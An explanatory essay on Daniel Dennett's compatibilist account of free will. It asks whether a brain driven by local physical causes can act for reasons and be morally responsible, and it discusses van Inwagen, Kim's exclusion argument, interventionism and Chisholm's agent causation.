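# Dennett's compatibilism: can a brain governed by local physical causes be morally responsible?

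## What does it mean to say that determinism rules out moral responsibility?

Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will and be morally responsible for what they do even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine all their actions. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) defended an unusually blunt form of it for about fifty years. He held that a brain always does what its present, local, mechanical circumstances cause it to do, and that most people with such brains still deserve credit and blame. Many philosophers and scientists think the first part of that claim rules out the second.

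A man finds a wallet on the floor of a café, with the owner's card and two hundred euros in it. He thinks about the owner, thinks about his rent, checks whether anyone is watching, and keeps the money. This description includes a choice, and most people would blame him for it. The same events can also be described as a series of physical causes, in a way that hardly mentions the man himself. Light reflects off the leather and reaches his retinas. Cells in his visual cortex fire and excite other cells. Connections formed over thirty years of life pass the activity along some routes and block it on others, until neurons in the motor cortex send signals down the spinal cord and his fingers close.

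The second description seems to excuse him because it resembles cases that really do excuse. Nobody blames a man who breaks a vase during an epileptic seizure, because a physical process moved his arm regardless of what he wanted. Every step in the brain-level description looks like that. No step is identified as his decision, and there is no gap between steps in which he could have intervened. The essay *Fully Caused*, on the website Naturalism.org, describes how people bristle at this picture. They feel that real credit and blame would require them to act on the chain of causes from outside it, a demand that Dennett mocked as "moral levitation". The essay answers that every act has causes, but only some causes, such as insanity, coercion or accident, are excuses. This accurately describes how people excuse one another, but the dispute is about whether they are right to draw the line there.

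Weinberg (2026) reports in *Where Intuitions Conflict* that the Yale philosopher Joshua Knobe reads the experimental evidence as showing that the same person often feels the pull of both descriptions at once. On this reading, the conflict is often within individuals, not just between people who favor different descriptions. If he is right, the puzzle will remain even after everyone has said which side they are on.

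### What determinism is

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows exactly one future. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer treats this as logical entailment, so that a full description of the world at time *t*, plus a statement of the laws, entails a full description of the world at every later time. Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws and match at one moment will therefore match at every later moment.

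The description has to cover a great deal, because anything it omits might affect what happens. Hoefer imagines a woman, Mary, who stays outdoors because a bright blue star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the light from that star was still outside the solar system, so a description of the solar system at that date would not be enough to determine what she would do. Assuming that nothing travels faster than light, the description would have to include everything within one light-month of her.

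This scale is part of what makes determinism alarming. In another of Hoefer's examples, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. The nearby causes look like his reasons for going: the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. The trip follows just as surely from the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, but that account leaves out Ted's reasons. Both accounts can be true of the same deterministic world, and much of Dennett's defence consists of drawing people's attention back to the nearby causes.

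Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free will or moral responsibility because our acts would result from distant causes. Matthew Talbert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, gives the best-known version of their case, Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument of 1983. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us. So their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us.

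In the introduction to Caruso and Dennett's *Just Deserts* (2021), a book-length debate, Gregg Caruso distinguishes two views of why determinism rules out responsibility, "leeway" and "source" incompatibilism. On the leeway view, the man in the café lacked a real alternative, since only one future was open to him. On the source view, the act did not ultimately originate with him. A compatibilist has to answer both, because the source objection would remain even if someone showed that responsible people don't need alternatives.

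### What determinism is not

Physicalism is the thesis that everything, minds included, is physical or fixed by the physical. It leaves open whether physical laws allow more than one future. A physicalist can believe that atoms decay by pure chance, and someone who believes in immaterial souls can be a determinist if they think souls obey exact laws too. The brain-level story about the wallet depends on something like physicalism, but not on determinism.

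Determinism is also different from predictability, though the most famous picture of it combines the two. In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and would be uncertain of nothing. But real predictors are part of the world they are predicting, and in chaotic systems tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail. The inhabitants of a deterministic world may therefore be unable to foresee even a small part of it. A random process can also be predictable overall. A lump of radium decays at a very steady rate even if each atom decays at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, for finite agents, predictability and determinism have no logical connection. The man's friends may have known that he would keep the money, which reflects badly on his character but has no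 bearing on whether the world is deterministic.

Fatalism is the idea that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Dennett thought that much of the dread of determinism is really dread of fatalism, which he called "determinism with you left out" in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 Reason interview about his book *Freedom Evolves*. The interviewer, Ronald Bailey, asked whether determinism would mean that John F. Kennedy's murder had been going to happen ever since the Big Bang. Dennett replied that a baseball thrown at your head is "going to" hit you until you notice it and duck. Likewise, he argued, nothing guaranteed the assassination independently of what people might have done. Kennedy could have overslept, for example.

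The example seems to me decisive against fatalism, because in a deterministic world the ducking is one of the causes, and without it the ball would hit you. It is much weaker against van Inwagen, who never supposed that ducking had no effect. The ball was going to hit you if we consider only its flight, but given the complete state of the world before the throw, it was always going to miss, because you were always going to duck. Dennett thought the first sense of "going to" was the one that matters to creatures who have to act. The incompatibilist asks why the second should not matter as well.

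### Why chance does not help

Nobody can yet say that physics has refuted determinism, although many people cite quantum mechanics against it. The theory's basic equation, Schrödinger's, is deterministic. Chance comes in with the "collapse" that some interpretations add when a measurement takes place. Other interpretations, including David Bohm's of 1952 and the many-worlds view, do without collapse.

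Even if determinism is false, the chance events might be too small or too rare to matter. Hoefer imagines a world in which a particle pops into existence once in a thousand years, within a region a thousand light-years in radius, and everything else is determined. Determinism is false in that world, but every worry about the wallet remains. Caruso, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), cites a related point from Ted Honderich that even with chance among the particles, "determinism-where-it-matters" would probably remain, at the level of choices and of ordinary electrochemical activity in the brain.

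Or suppose that chance does affect the brain, and a random event at one synapse makes the man keep the wallet. If the event had gone the other way, he would have handed it in, and nothing about him explains the difference. The causes of his act are still local and physical, but now they are partly random, and they are no more obviously up to him than deterministic causes would be.

Dennett held that randomness neither adds to responsibility nor reduces it. In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris had claimed that people can take no credit for whatever indeterminism brings about. Dennett's *Reflections on "Free Will"* (2014) gave a contrived counterexample. To save the world from a space pirate, you must answer three yes-or-no questions on a gadget with a button and a foot pedal for each answer. After each question, a light controlled by a random quantum event indicates whether to use your hands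 or your feet. Laplace's intelligence could not have predicted your movements, but you still saved the world by knowing, for example, that Chicago isn't the capital of Illinois. The example refutes Harris's general claim because chance determines only which limbs you use, not your answers. It doesn't address the harder case in which chance determines whether someone steals.

So the worry remains even if determinism is false. The brain-level story troubles people because factors the man did not choose seem to account entirely for what he did, and they would still seem to if a few of them were random.

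### What "responsible" means

Moral responsibility is easily confused with causal responsibility, which a person has for whatever they cause. A toddler can be causally responsible for a fire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so is someone for an explosion they set off by flipping a light switch, with no reason to expect it. Neither is morally responsible for what followed. Determinism doesn't rule out causal responsibility, since in a deterministic world the man's hand still moves the money into his pocket.

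A person is *answerable* for an act when it is connected with their capacity for judgement so that others may fairly ask, "Why did you do that?", and expect a reason. If the reason is poor, they may ask for an apology or a change of ways. Thomas Scanlon and Hilary Bok developed this notion, and even Derk Pereboom, one of the leading philosophers who deny that anybody deserves blame, accepts it. On Pereboom's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, calling a thief to account makes sense whether or not he deserves anything, because it protects future victims, can mend relations with the current victim, and may improve the thief.

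The dispute over determinism is mainly about moral responsibility in the *basic desert* sense. On Pereboom's definition, which most of the literature now uses, a person is responsible in this sense if they would deserve blame just because they did the act, understanding that it was wrong, or praise just because they did it, understanding that it was exemplary. The desert is "basic" because it does not depend on any further good, such as deterrence, or on any social agreement. Sceptics sometimes test for belief in basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments in an afterlife, where neither can have any further use. Anyone who thinks this judge should treat the café thief even slightly worse than an honest person believes in basic desert.

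The claim that determinism rules out moral responsibility is therefore false if responsibility means causing an outcome. If it means answerability, Pereboom himself would not make the claim. If it means basic desert, the claim is serious and still open, though it is also disputed whether Dennett needed basic desert at all.

### Who holds what

Incompatibilists disagree about what follows from their view. *Libertarians* (the term here is unrelated to politics) say that people plainly have free will, so determinism must be false. One libertarian, Roderick Chisholm, held that agents cause their choices without any event in their history causing them to do so, and he conceded that every free choice would then be a little miracle. *Free will sceptics* say that nobody has the free will needed for basic desert. The older sceptics, such as the eighteenth-century French philosopher Baron d'Holbach,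 were *hard determinists*, who reached this conclusion because they believed determinism was true. Pereboom, a *hard incompatibilist*, thinks that determinism would rule out basic desert, and so would the kind of chance that physics might supply.

PhilPapers' *Free will* survey page gives the share of professional philosophers who accept or lean towards each view.

| Position | Central claim | Holder | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
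|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Free will can exist even if determinism is true | Dennett | 59.1% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | Determinism would rule out free will; people have free will; so determinism is false | Chisholm | 13.8% | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| Free will scepticism ("no free will" in the survey) | Nobody has the free will that basic desert requires | d'Holbach (hard determinist), Pereboom (hard incompatibilist) | 12.2% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

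The first two columns of figures are the best comparison, because PhilPapers matched 99 departments in 2009 with 100 similar ones in 2020 and left out people who endorsed a combination of views. Between those years, compatibilism gained nearly four points and both rival views fell slightly. The last column covers a broader population of 1,758 respondents, so its higher figure for libertarianism doesn't show that libertarianism has become more popular.

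Dennett liked to cite the 2009 survey numbers against scientists who dismiss free will, and he described the smallest group as hard determinists. But the option that group chose read "no free will", which fits Pereboom, who denies free will whether or not determinism is true, as well as a hard determinist like d'Holbach. The survey also grouped together compatibilists who disagree about punishment. One who thinks that criminals deserve to suffer would give the same answer as Dennett, who did not think so.

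### Dennett's work on the question

Dennett studied at Harvard and then at Oxford under Gilbert Ryle, who ridiculed the immaterial soul as "the ghost in the machine". He taught at Tufts University for five decades. His essay "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973) argued that a mechanical explanation of what a body does need not cancel an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. *Elbow Room* (1984) examined the fears that make determinism seem dreadful and asked which varieties of free will are worth wanting. *Freedom Evolves* (2003) traced how those varieties evolved, from simple organisms that avoid harm to people who can discuss their reasons. *Just Deserts*, his last book on the subject, grew out of an argument with Caruso in Beirut in 2018, and much of it concerns blame and punishment. His central claim changed little over those years. As he told Bailey in the Reason interview, the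 brains of responsible people obey the same physics as the brains of people who cannot take responsibility, but they are organised in a way that lets them take in information, respond to reasons and reflect on what they are doing.

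## How can a brain driven by local physical causes act for reasons?

The man in the café can be responsible for keeping the money only if he kept it for a reason. His reason was that he had rent to pay and thought nobody was watching. A reason like this is about something, such as a landlord or a witness, and it can be good or bad. Neurons don't respond to what a reason is about or to whether it is good. A neuron fires when enough transmitter molecules reach its receptors, and it would fire just the same if the thought it helped to carry were false. So we need to explain how something made of neurons could act on reasons before we can ask whether his reasons make him blameworthy.

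Dennett took up this problem as a graduate student at Oxford in the early 1960s, when he knew almost nothing about the relevant science. In his 1994 "Self-Portrait" (also circulated as *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy*), he recalls that his guesses about possible brain mechanisms always led to the same conclusion. A brain was going to do what "current, local, mechanical circumstances" caused it to do, whatever it ought to do and whatever its states meant. The man's childhood can move his hand tonight only through traces it left in his brain. His present expectation of the owner's distress tomorrow can also move his hand, but the future distress itself cannot.

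Dennett also concluded that, over a long time, evolution can design brains that very reliably do the right thing from the point of view of meaning. He called the two conclusions together the foundation of everything he had done since.

### How a syntactic engine imitates a semantic engine

A *syntactic engine* is a device whose parts respond only to physical features such as shape, force and timing. A *semantic engine* would respond directly to what things mean. Dennett thought that a semantic engine is physically impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, and that brains are syntactic engines that mimic one.

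The mimicry might begin in a small animal that hawks hunt. A diving hawk usually casts a dark patch that spreads quickly across the animal's retina. Nothing in the animal's head can detect danger as such, but a few connected cells can respond to the spreading patch, because that is a matter of light and timing. In some animals, by an accident of inheritance, those cells also connect to the nerves that drive the legs, so the patch makes the animals bolt. Hawks catch fewer of these animals, which therefore leave more young. After many generations, nearly every member of the species bolts when the patch spreads. Light and wiring make each animal do roughly what a detector of danger would do.

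The animal will also bolt from a falling leaf. If it loses enough food to false alarms, selection will favour wiring that cancels the response when the patch drifts instead of diving. Learning makes similar adjustments within one lifetime by strengthening connections that have led to good results, and Dennett described it as a kind of evolution in the brain. The causes at work in the animal today are all local and physical, but they work through wiring that exists because earlier versions of it happened to detect hawks.

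A person's intelligence takes far more of this, and Dennett proposed to explain it as the work of a team of less intelligent subsystems, each made up of stupider ones, down to parts so stupid that a simple mechanism can do their job. The parts at the bottom understand nothing. He advised people not to ask at which level real understanding disappears, because he thought there was no sharp line. Mammals evolved so gradually that no animal was the first mammal, and he thought meaning developed in the same way.

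Dennett's "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), uses a simpler device to show where the meaning of a physical state comes from. The device is a "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts or rejects quarters. When a quarter drops in, the two-bitser goes into a physical state, Q, which amounts to "I accept a genuine US quarter now". Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q, and sometimes a good quarter fails to. Nothing in the device distinguishes these mistakes from successes, since a slug causes Q by the same physical laws as a quarter. They count as mistakes because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

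Now somebody moves the device to a drinks machine in Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as US quarters, so they put the device into Q too. Nothing inside the device has changed, but its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, and if a US quarter triggers Q, the device has accepted it by mistake. An engineer who knew everything about Q but nothing about how the device was used could not work out which coins the device was for.

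Dennett said the same rules apply to people, with natural selection in place of the engineers, and concluded that no deeper facts fix what our thoughts mean. He imagined a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it "glug" too. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions settles whether they have made a mistake or whether the word covered both gases all along.

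Other naturalists resist this. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Ruth Millikan, who agrees with Dennett that natural selection is central to understanding the mind, traces their disagreement to his starting point. Dennett interprets even nature's designs by treating nature as if it had purposes, which always leaves some freedom of interpretation. On Millikan's theory, a device's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused them to be copied, which is a historical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

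The dispute matters for blame because blame usually depends on what a person was thinking. If the café thief's state of mind could equally well count as "I am stealing this" or "nobody will miss this", and there were no fact about which was correct, it would be unclear what to blame him for. Dennett replied that such ties are possible in principle but extremely unlikely in practice. That seems right for adults. A two-bitser has one relevant state and one job, so changing its surroundings is enough to change what that state means. But an interpretation of a man has to fit thousands of connected beliefs and habits, as well as his answers to questions.

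### What a complete list of causes can leave out

Even if scientists could trace every local cause in the man's head, they might still miss something. Dennett illustrates this with a fable, *Two Black Boxes*, which first appeared in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A copper wire joins two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 on-or-off signals. They open the boxes and find an ordinary computer in each.

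They can now follow any string through B's program to the light it turns on, and they understand every step. Yet they cannot find anything the red strings have in common, and they cannot predict which light a new string will turn on without running it through the program. If they alter a single signal in a string from A, the amber light nearly always comes on.

Then the builders, Al and Bo, arrive and explain that each had spent years filling a computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes A pick a sentence listed as true in its database and send it in English, coded as ons and offs. B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. It flashes red if the sentence is true by that database, green if it is false, and amber if the signals don't spell an English sentence. With this explanation, anybody can compose a new string that turns on the red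 light, such as the code for "Houses are bigger than peanuts." The explanation also accounts for the one press in a billion that had turned on the wrong light, because the two databases differ on that sentence.

The scientists could explain each flash completely, but not why so many physically different strings had the same effect. Dennett granted that the red strings are not exactly the true ones, since the databases contain some errors. A red string is closer to "a fairly short English sentence that B counts as true". He also granted that some enormously complicated physical description must pick out the red strings. But nobody could find or use it, while the description in terms of truth is short enough for a child to apply.

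A critic may object that the boxes work only because Al and Bo, who understand English, built them. Dennett asked what would change if Al and Bo had been hiding inside the boxes, following the same scheme by hand. Scientists could trace the signals through Bo's brain and would find one physical step after another there too. This answer works against anyone who accepts that Bo's brain is a physical system, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that Bo's understanding is something beyond what his brain does.

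### Does a mechanical explanation displace the man's reasons?

Dennett first applied these ideas to responsibility in "Mechanism and Responsibility", which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of nature to work out the effects of the electrical inputs, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine works as its makers intended and predicts its move from the program. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the machine is roughly rational and predicts that it will make the best move given the information it has. Even the designers of the better chess programs of the time had to use the intentional stance to play against them.

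Taking the intentional stance involves no moral commitment. A hunter who predicts where a tiger will go by asking what it wants is treating it as rational, even though he intends to shoot it. Dennett used the term *personal stance* for treating something as a member of the moral community as well. The personal stance presupposes the intentional stance, so if a mechanical explanation of the café thief's movements ruled out his having beliefs and desires, nobody could be right to blame him.

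Several philosophers of the time, including John Hospers and Norman Malcolm, thought that once we have the full mechanical explanation of an action, the explanation by reasons is false. They generalised from cases in which we give up looking for a motive after finding a physical cause. As with the seizure that breaks a vase, we stop looking for a motive once a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge caused what looked like a well-aimed kick. Similarly, if a man never says the word "father", a psychoanalyst may suspect hidden hatred and a layman may suspect a bet, but we drop both theories when a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain.

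Dennett replied that in each of these cases something has broken and the explanation is short, and that neither feature has anything to do with mechanism. We usually look for physical explanations only when something fails to work as it should, so we come to associate them with failure. If a physiologist gave us twenty volumes of fine print describing how a healthy man's brain controls his behaviour, the lesion case would give us no grounds for expecting them to show that he had no reasons.

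He added an example from arithmetic. Someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Normally you would do the multiplication and say yes. If someone has just dropped the calculator, you have to examine its parts instead. You stop relying on the assumption that it calculates correctly, but you don't assume that it calculates incorrectly. If it works, physical causes made it display 108, and 108 is still the right answer. In the same way, even though a man's response had to follow from its causes, it may still have been sensible.

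Dennett thought that arguments affect causal chains, and that the familiar claim that you can argue with a reason but not with a causal chain is false if it denies this. An argument sets air moving, the air moves an eardrum, and the eardrum starts changes deep in the brain. If the man's friend had said, "She'll need that money to get home," the causes of what he did next would have been different, and he might have handed the wallet in. On this account, it matters whether an input affects someone as information or by a short circuit. If you creep up behind a man and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but not because you asked him to.

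Dennett tested the idea on implanted beliefs. Suppose a surgeon makes Tom, an only child, believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, Tom mentions the brother at a party, cannot think of a name or a face, and quickly drops the belief. His reason is intact, so he is responsible for anything rash he does before checking. In another, he insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother, and no evidence changes his mind. He has lost too much of his rationality to be held responsible. In a third, the surgeon has implanted a whole network of false memories, so Tom can supply the brother's name and childhood stories. He is excused only if a reasonable person taking normal care would not have discovered that the memories were false. The belief has a physical cause in every version, and Tom's responsibility depends on how far he can still use evidence to correct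 it.

Malcolm also argued that if mechanism rules out intentional action, nobody can assert mechanism without refuting it, because asserting something is an intentional action. Dennett accepted that people cannot give up the intentional stance altogether, since anyone who argued for doing so would be treating an audience as rational. But this counts against mechanism only if mechanical and intentional explanations exclude each other, which was the point at issue. Malcolm ended his essay by admitting that he had not proved that they do, and he hoped someone would produce a convincing defence of the opposite view.

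"Mechanism and Responsibility" shows that the seizure and the lesion do not support his principle. But it does not show that reasons affect what a body does, because a description can be true and useful without naming a cause.

### Organisation, not physics

If having a brain driven by physical causes does not excuse everyone from responsibility, something else must explain why some people are excused. Dennett's explanation was how their brains are organised. A much simpler brain helps to show what he meant.

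The brain of the digger wasp *Sphex* can handle few situations. Before laying her eggs, the wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then comes out and pulls it inside. This looks like foresight, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is checking, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Dennett pointed out in "Mechanism and Responsibility" that a designer could keep adding routines to deal with such tricks, but some situation would always defeat the wasp. The same must be true of any finite mechanism, including a person. He inferred that people are imperfectly rational, which few dispute.

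In the Reason interview, Dennett borrowed a contrast from the artificial intelligence theorist Gary Drescher. A "situation-action machine" follows a list of rules for what to do in each situation. A "choice machine" works out what would probably happen under each option and picks the outcome it values most. The same physics governs both. Most people are choice machines that can also reflect on what they are doing and discuss it with others.

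The claim fits the way we excuse people. We forgive a toddler for breaking a vase without checking the physics of the toddler's brain. But the claim doesn't specify how much organisation is enough, and Dennett admitted that we can't tell with some people. Nor does it answer the objection that nobody chose the organisation of their own brain, which concerns the sources of a person's character. At this stage, we need some assurance that responding to reasons is part of what moves the body.

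### If physical causes suffice, what is left for reasons to do?

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in the 1640s how an immaterial mind could move a material body. Dennett did not believe in immaterial minds, but a similar question arises without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that most philosophers have given up immaterial minds and now ask how mental *properties* could matter to behaviour. Fred Dretske observed that when a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word at the right pitch, the word's meaning has no effect on the glass. The meaning of a thought may likewise have no effect on how an arm moves.

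Much of the recent debate, as Raatikainen (2018) notes, has concerned one argument for this conclusion, the *causal exclusion argument* of Jaegwon Kim. Applied to the café, it runs as follows:

1. If the movement of the man's hand has a cause at a given moment, it has a physical cause at that moment which is sufficient for it.
2. His having a certain reason depends on the physical state of his brain, but it is not the same thing as any physical property of his brain.
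3. An event with one sufficient cause does not also have a separate one, except in unusual cases, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at once.
4. So his reason did not cause his hand to move.

If chance plays a part in the brain, the first premise of Kim's argument can be restated as "physical causes fix the probability of the movement", and the conclusion still follows. The argument also does not depend on the brain experiments that people cite against free will. Those experiments concern when conscious decisions occur, and the argument would apply even if every decision came well before the movement.

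Dennett did not want to take the simplest escape, which is to deny the second premise and say that the man's reason is a state of his brain. In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he argued that matching mental items with brain states rests on a confusion. According to Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), he argued this because he thought mental terms belong only in non-mechanistic explanations. He later imagined people who speak of "having fatigues" where we speak of being tired, and who want to know which bodily events their fatigues are. He thought they needed to be talked out of the question, and he felt much the same way about asking which piece of brain tissue is a particular belief.

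Dennett's own reply was that beliefs are patterns, and that patterns can be real. His *Real Patterns* (1991) gives an exact test. A picture made of 900 black and white dots can always be transmitted by listing the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, a much shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88...". On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody ever thinks of it.

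He then applied the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Conway devised. Each cell is on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. That rule is the whole physics of this world, which is deterministic. Yet small shapes called gliders travel across the grid, others called eaters consume them, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such pieces, using on the order of ten trillion cells. If that computer were playing chess, an observer who knew the rule could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of ticks, but one who saw that it was playing chess could just look for a good move. The saving in calculation is as large with people. It is easy to predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick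 at him, but hopeless to predict it by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

Jonathan Bennett set a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Explaining behaviour by goals and beliefs is justified only when no single mechanism unifies that behaviour. People and the black boxes meet this condition, but a thermostat doesn't, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

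This is a good answer to anyone who says that beliefs are imaginary, but Kim could accept all of it. A car's shadow moving along a wall is a real pattern by Dennett's test, because it takes few words to describe and its position now is an excellent guide to its position a second later. But no position of the shadow causes the next one, because the car and the sun cause them all. Dennett offered the black boxes as his reply to the charge that he had made meaning a similar by-product. Pressing button *a* causes the red light to flash, and only truth explains why it does so every time. But moving from "truth explains the regularity" to "truth is a cause" requires a theory of causation.

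The most promising theory of causation for Dennett's purposes is *interventionism*, which James Woodward developed in detail. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant causes steady, would change the second. We can apply this test to the signals on the wire. If we replace "Whales don't fly" with "Houses are bigger than peanuts", most of the signals change, but the red light still flashes. If we replace it with "Whales do fly", the light turns green even though only a few signals change. So the red flash depends on whether B counts the sentence as true, and not on most of the physical details of the signals.

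The same test works in the café. If the man had believed that a waiter was watching, he would have handed the wallet in. If his belief that nobody was watching had been held in a slightly different set of neurons, he would still have kept the wallet. So his belief made the difference, not the exact pattern of firing. Christian List and Peter Menzies used this reasoning to attack Kim's third premise directly. They argued that when an effect would survive small changes in the underlying physics, its cause is the higher-level property, not the precise physical one. In *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Beakley argues more generally that Kim's accusation fails on many accounts of causation from the philosophy of science.

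The test faces two difficulties. First, it requires changing one factor while holding the others steady, but nobody can change the man's belief while leaving his whole physical state as it was, because the belief depends on that state. Michael Baumgartner argued that beliefs therefore never pass the test as Woodward's theory was originally worded. Woodward amended the theory so that the test need not hold fixed the physical states on which a belief depends. The amendment is sensible because it drops a demand that is impossible to meet, but a follower of Kim will say that it assumes what needed proof. Second, someone who thinks of causing as a kind of pushing or producing will feel that only the neurons push. Interventionists can reply only by asking what the pushing adds once we know what depends on what.

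The other difficulty is that the meaning of a brain state may make no difference to what the state causes. The two-bitser's state Q releases a can of drink whether it means "quarter" or, in Panama, "balboa", so changing the meaning changes nothing that happens next. If human thoughts also owe their meaning partly to history and surroundings, their meaning may have no effect either. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejects the assumption that what a mental state can cause must depend only on its local microstructure, and complains that Dennett was too ready to grant it. Even the drinks machine gives Lalor some support. The use of Q to detect balboas does not help to release today's can, but it explains why the owner keeps the device in the machine. Likewise, natural selection and learning preserve some connections in a brain because of what those connections have tracked, so meaning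 helps explain how the man came to have a brain that works as it does. Meaning adds no extra push at the moment when his fingers close, and Dennett could not consistently have asked for one, since he said that local circumstances do all the pushing.

### Is imitating reason the same as reasoning?

Some readers think Dennett's word "mimic" concedes that meaning does not really move us. *Reading Dennett* (2014), a post on the blog Agent Intellect, calls his position self-defeating. We experience ourselves going to the fridge because we are thirsty and believe there is juice in it. If Dennett is right, the post argues, bits of matter cause everything we do, and the meaning of our thoughts only seems to move us. In that case no one would believe anything because of good reasons, and the same would be true of Dennett's belief in his own theory.

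Part of this objection is the exclusion argument again, that marks on a page are enough to explain everything, so the meaning of the poem explains nothing. The black boxes and the interventionist test answer it as well as they answered Kim. The charge about rationality needs a separate answer. Having physical causes doesn't make a belief less reasonable if those causes would have produced a different belief had the evidence been different. The calculator's circuits make it display 108, and we should trust it only because its answers depend on those circuits in an orderly way.

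A reader commenting on the post raises a neater objection, that brains can't mimic semantic engines if, as Dennett said, there can be none. But a thing can approximate an ideal that nothing meets. Engineers make nearly frictionless surfaces, although no surface is without friction. Dennett's semantic engine is such an ideal, a reasoner that misleading appearances could never fool.

A critic can still object that approximating a response to meaning is different from understanding. Some imitations clearly fall short of the real thing, as a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a machine that imitates adding well enough has added. The real disagreement is over which kind of case understanding resembles, and Dennett doubted that argument alone would settle it. People who start from physical science and look at minds from outside find it natural that meaning should emerge by degrees from mechanisms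 that have none, while those who start from introspection find this outrageous, because nothing seems more certain to them than that they grasp their own thoughts directly. Dennett regarded this certainty as a benign illusion, a by-product of how brains work.

The café thief may not need more than Dennett gave him, at least to be answerable for what he did. If his brain reliably lets him follow what people say to him and act differently because of it, it makes sense to ask him why he kept the money. A sceptic about basic desert can accept this and still object that the man did not make his own brain.

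## Must a responsible person be an uncaused source of action?

The man in the café who kept the wallet did not make his own brain. It was shaped by his genes, his parents and thirty years of events, most of which he never chose. Many people feel that the blame should therefore pass to whatever made him this way, unless at some point he started something himself. Dennett thought nobody could meet this standard. In *Freedom Evolves* he described it as the belief that a free chooser must be "suspended, isolated from the push and pull" of causes, so that nothing causes the decisions "except you", which he called *moral levitation*.

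In a 2003 interview with Publishers Weekly about the book, Dennett discussed his comparison between an immaterial soul and the "magic feather" in Disney's *Dumbo*. Dumbo believes the feather makes him fly, but he actually flies with his ears. Dennett thought that people likewise have the abilities responsibility requires, but credit them to an immaterial soul that they neither have nor need.

Tom Clark (2004), in *The Moral Levitation of David Brooks*, found an example of this belief in a *New York Times* column by Brooks about Dylan Klebold, one of the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School. Brooks called Klebold "a self-initiating moral agent" and said that neither his school nor his parents had determined his behaviour. Clark replied that Klebold's biology, parents, friends and access to guns had all helped to produce the killings, and that he was still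 a moral agent because he had reached the age of reason and undoubtedly knew that what he planned was wrong. People are not "moral levitators", Clark wrote, and don't need to be. He credits Dennett with the term "moral levitation" for the requirement that a responsible person be an uncaused source of action, and seems to have coined "moral levitators" himself for people who would meet it.

Clark's best argument is that holding people responsible affects what they do. The prospect of having to answer for an act changes how most people behave, and it couldn't if their choices were independent of causes. This is a good argument against the view that choices are completely isolated from causes. But Brooks had said only that two influences did not determine what Klebold did, and an influence can affect an outcome without determining it. Brooks may not have been requiring that choices be independent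 of causes. Whether any libertarian philosopher requires this depends on the details of their theory.

### Agents as causes

Roderick Chisholm came closest to requiring that a responsible person be an uncaused source of action. In "Human Freedom and the Self", a 1964 lecture, he used Aristotle's example of a man's hand moving a staff, which moves a stone. Muscles move the hand, and an event in the brain sets off the muscles. If an earlier event caused the brain event, the chain of causes goes back beyond anything the man did. If nothing caused it, it was an accident. Chisholm's solution was that the man himself caused the brain event, and that no earlier event caused him to do so. Philosophers call this *agent causation*. Chisholm accepted that it gives each of us a power some would reserve for God, that of a "prime mover unmoved".

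Chisholm also raised the hardest question for his own view, which is how the man's causing the brain event differs from the event's simply happening. He could answer only that in one case the man caused it. He added that believers in ordinary causation have no better answer when asked what causing adds to one event's following another. This reply is weaker than it looks, because with ordinary causes we can at least change one thing and see whether another changes. With agent causation, we have nothing to change, because the thief's whole history up to the moment of choice could be the same whether he keeps the wallet or hands it in. If he keeps it, nothing about him explains why he caused that choice and not the other.

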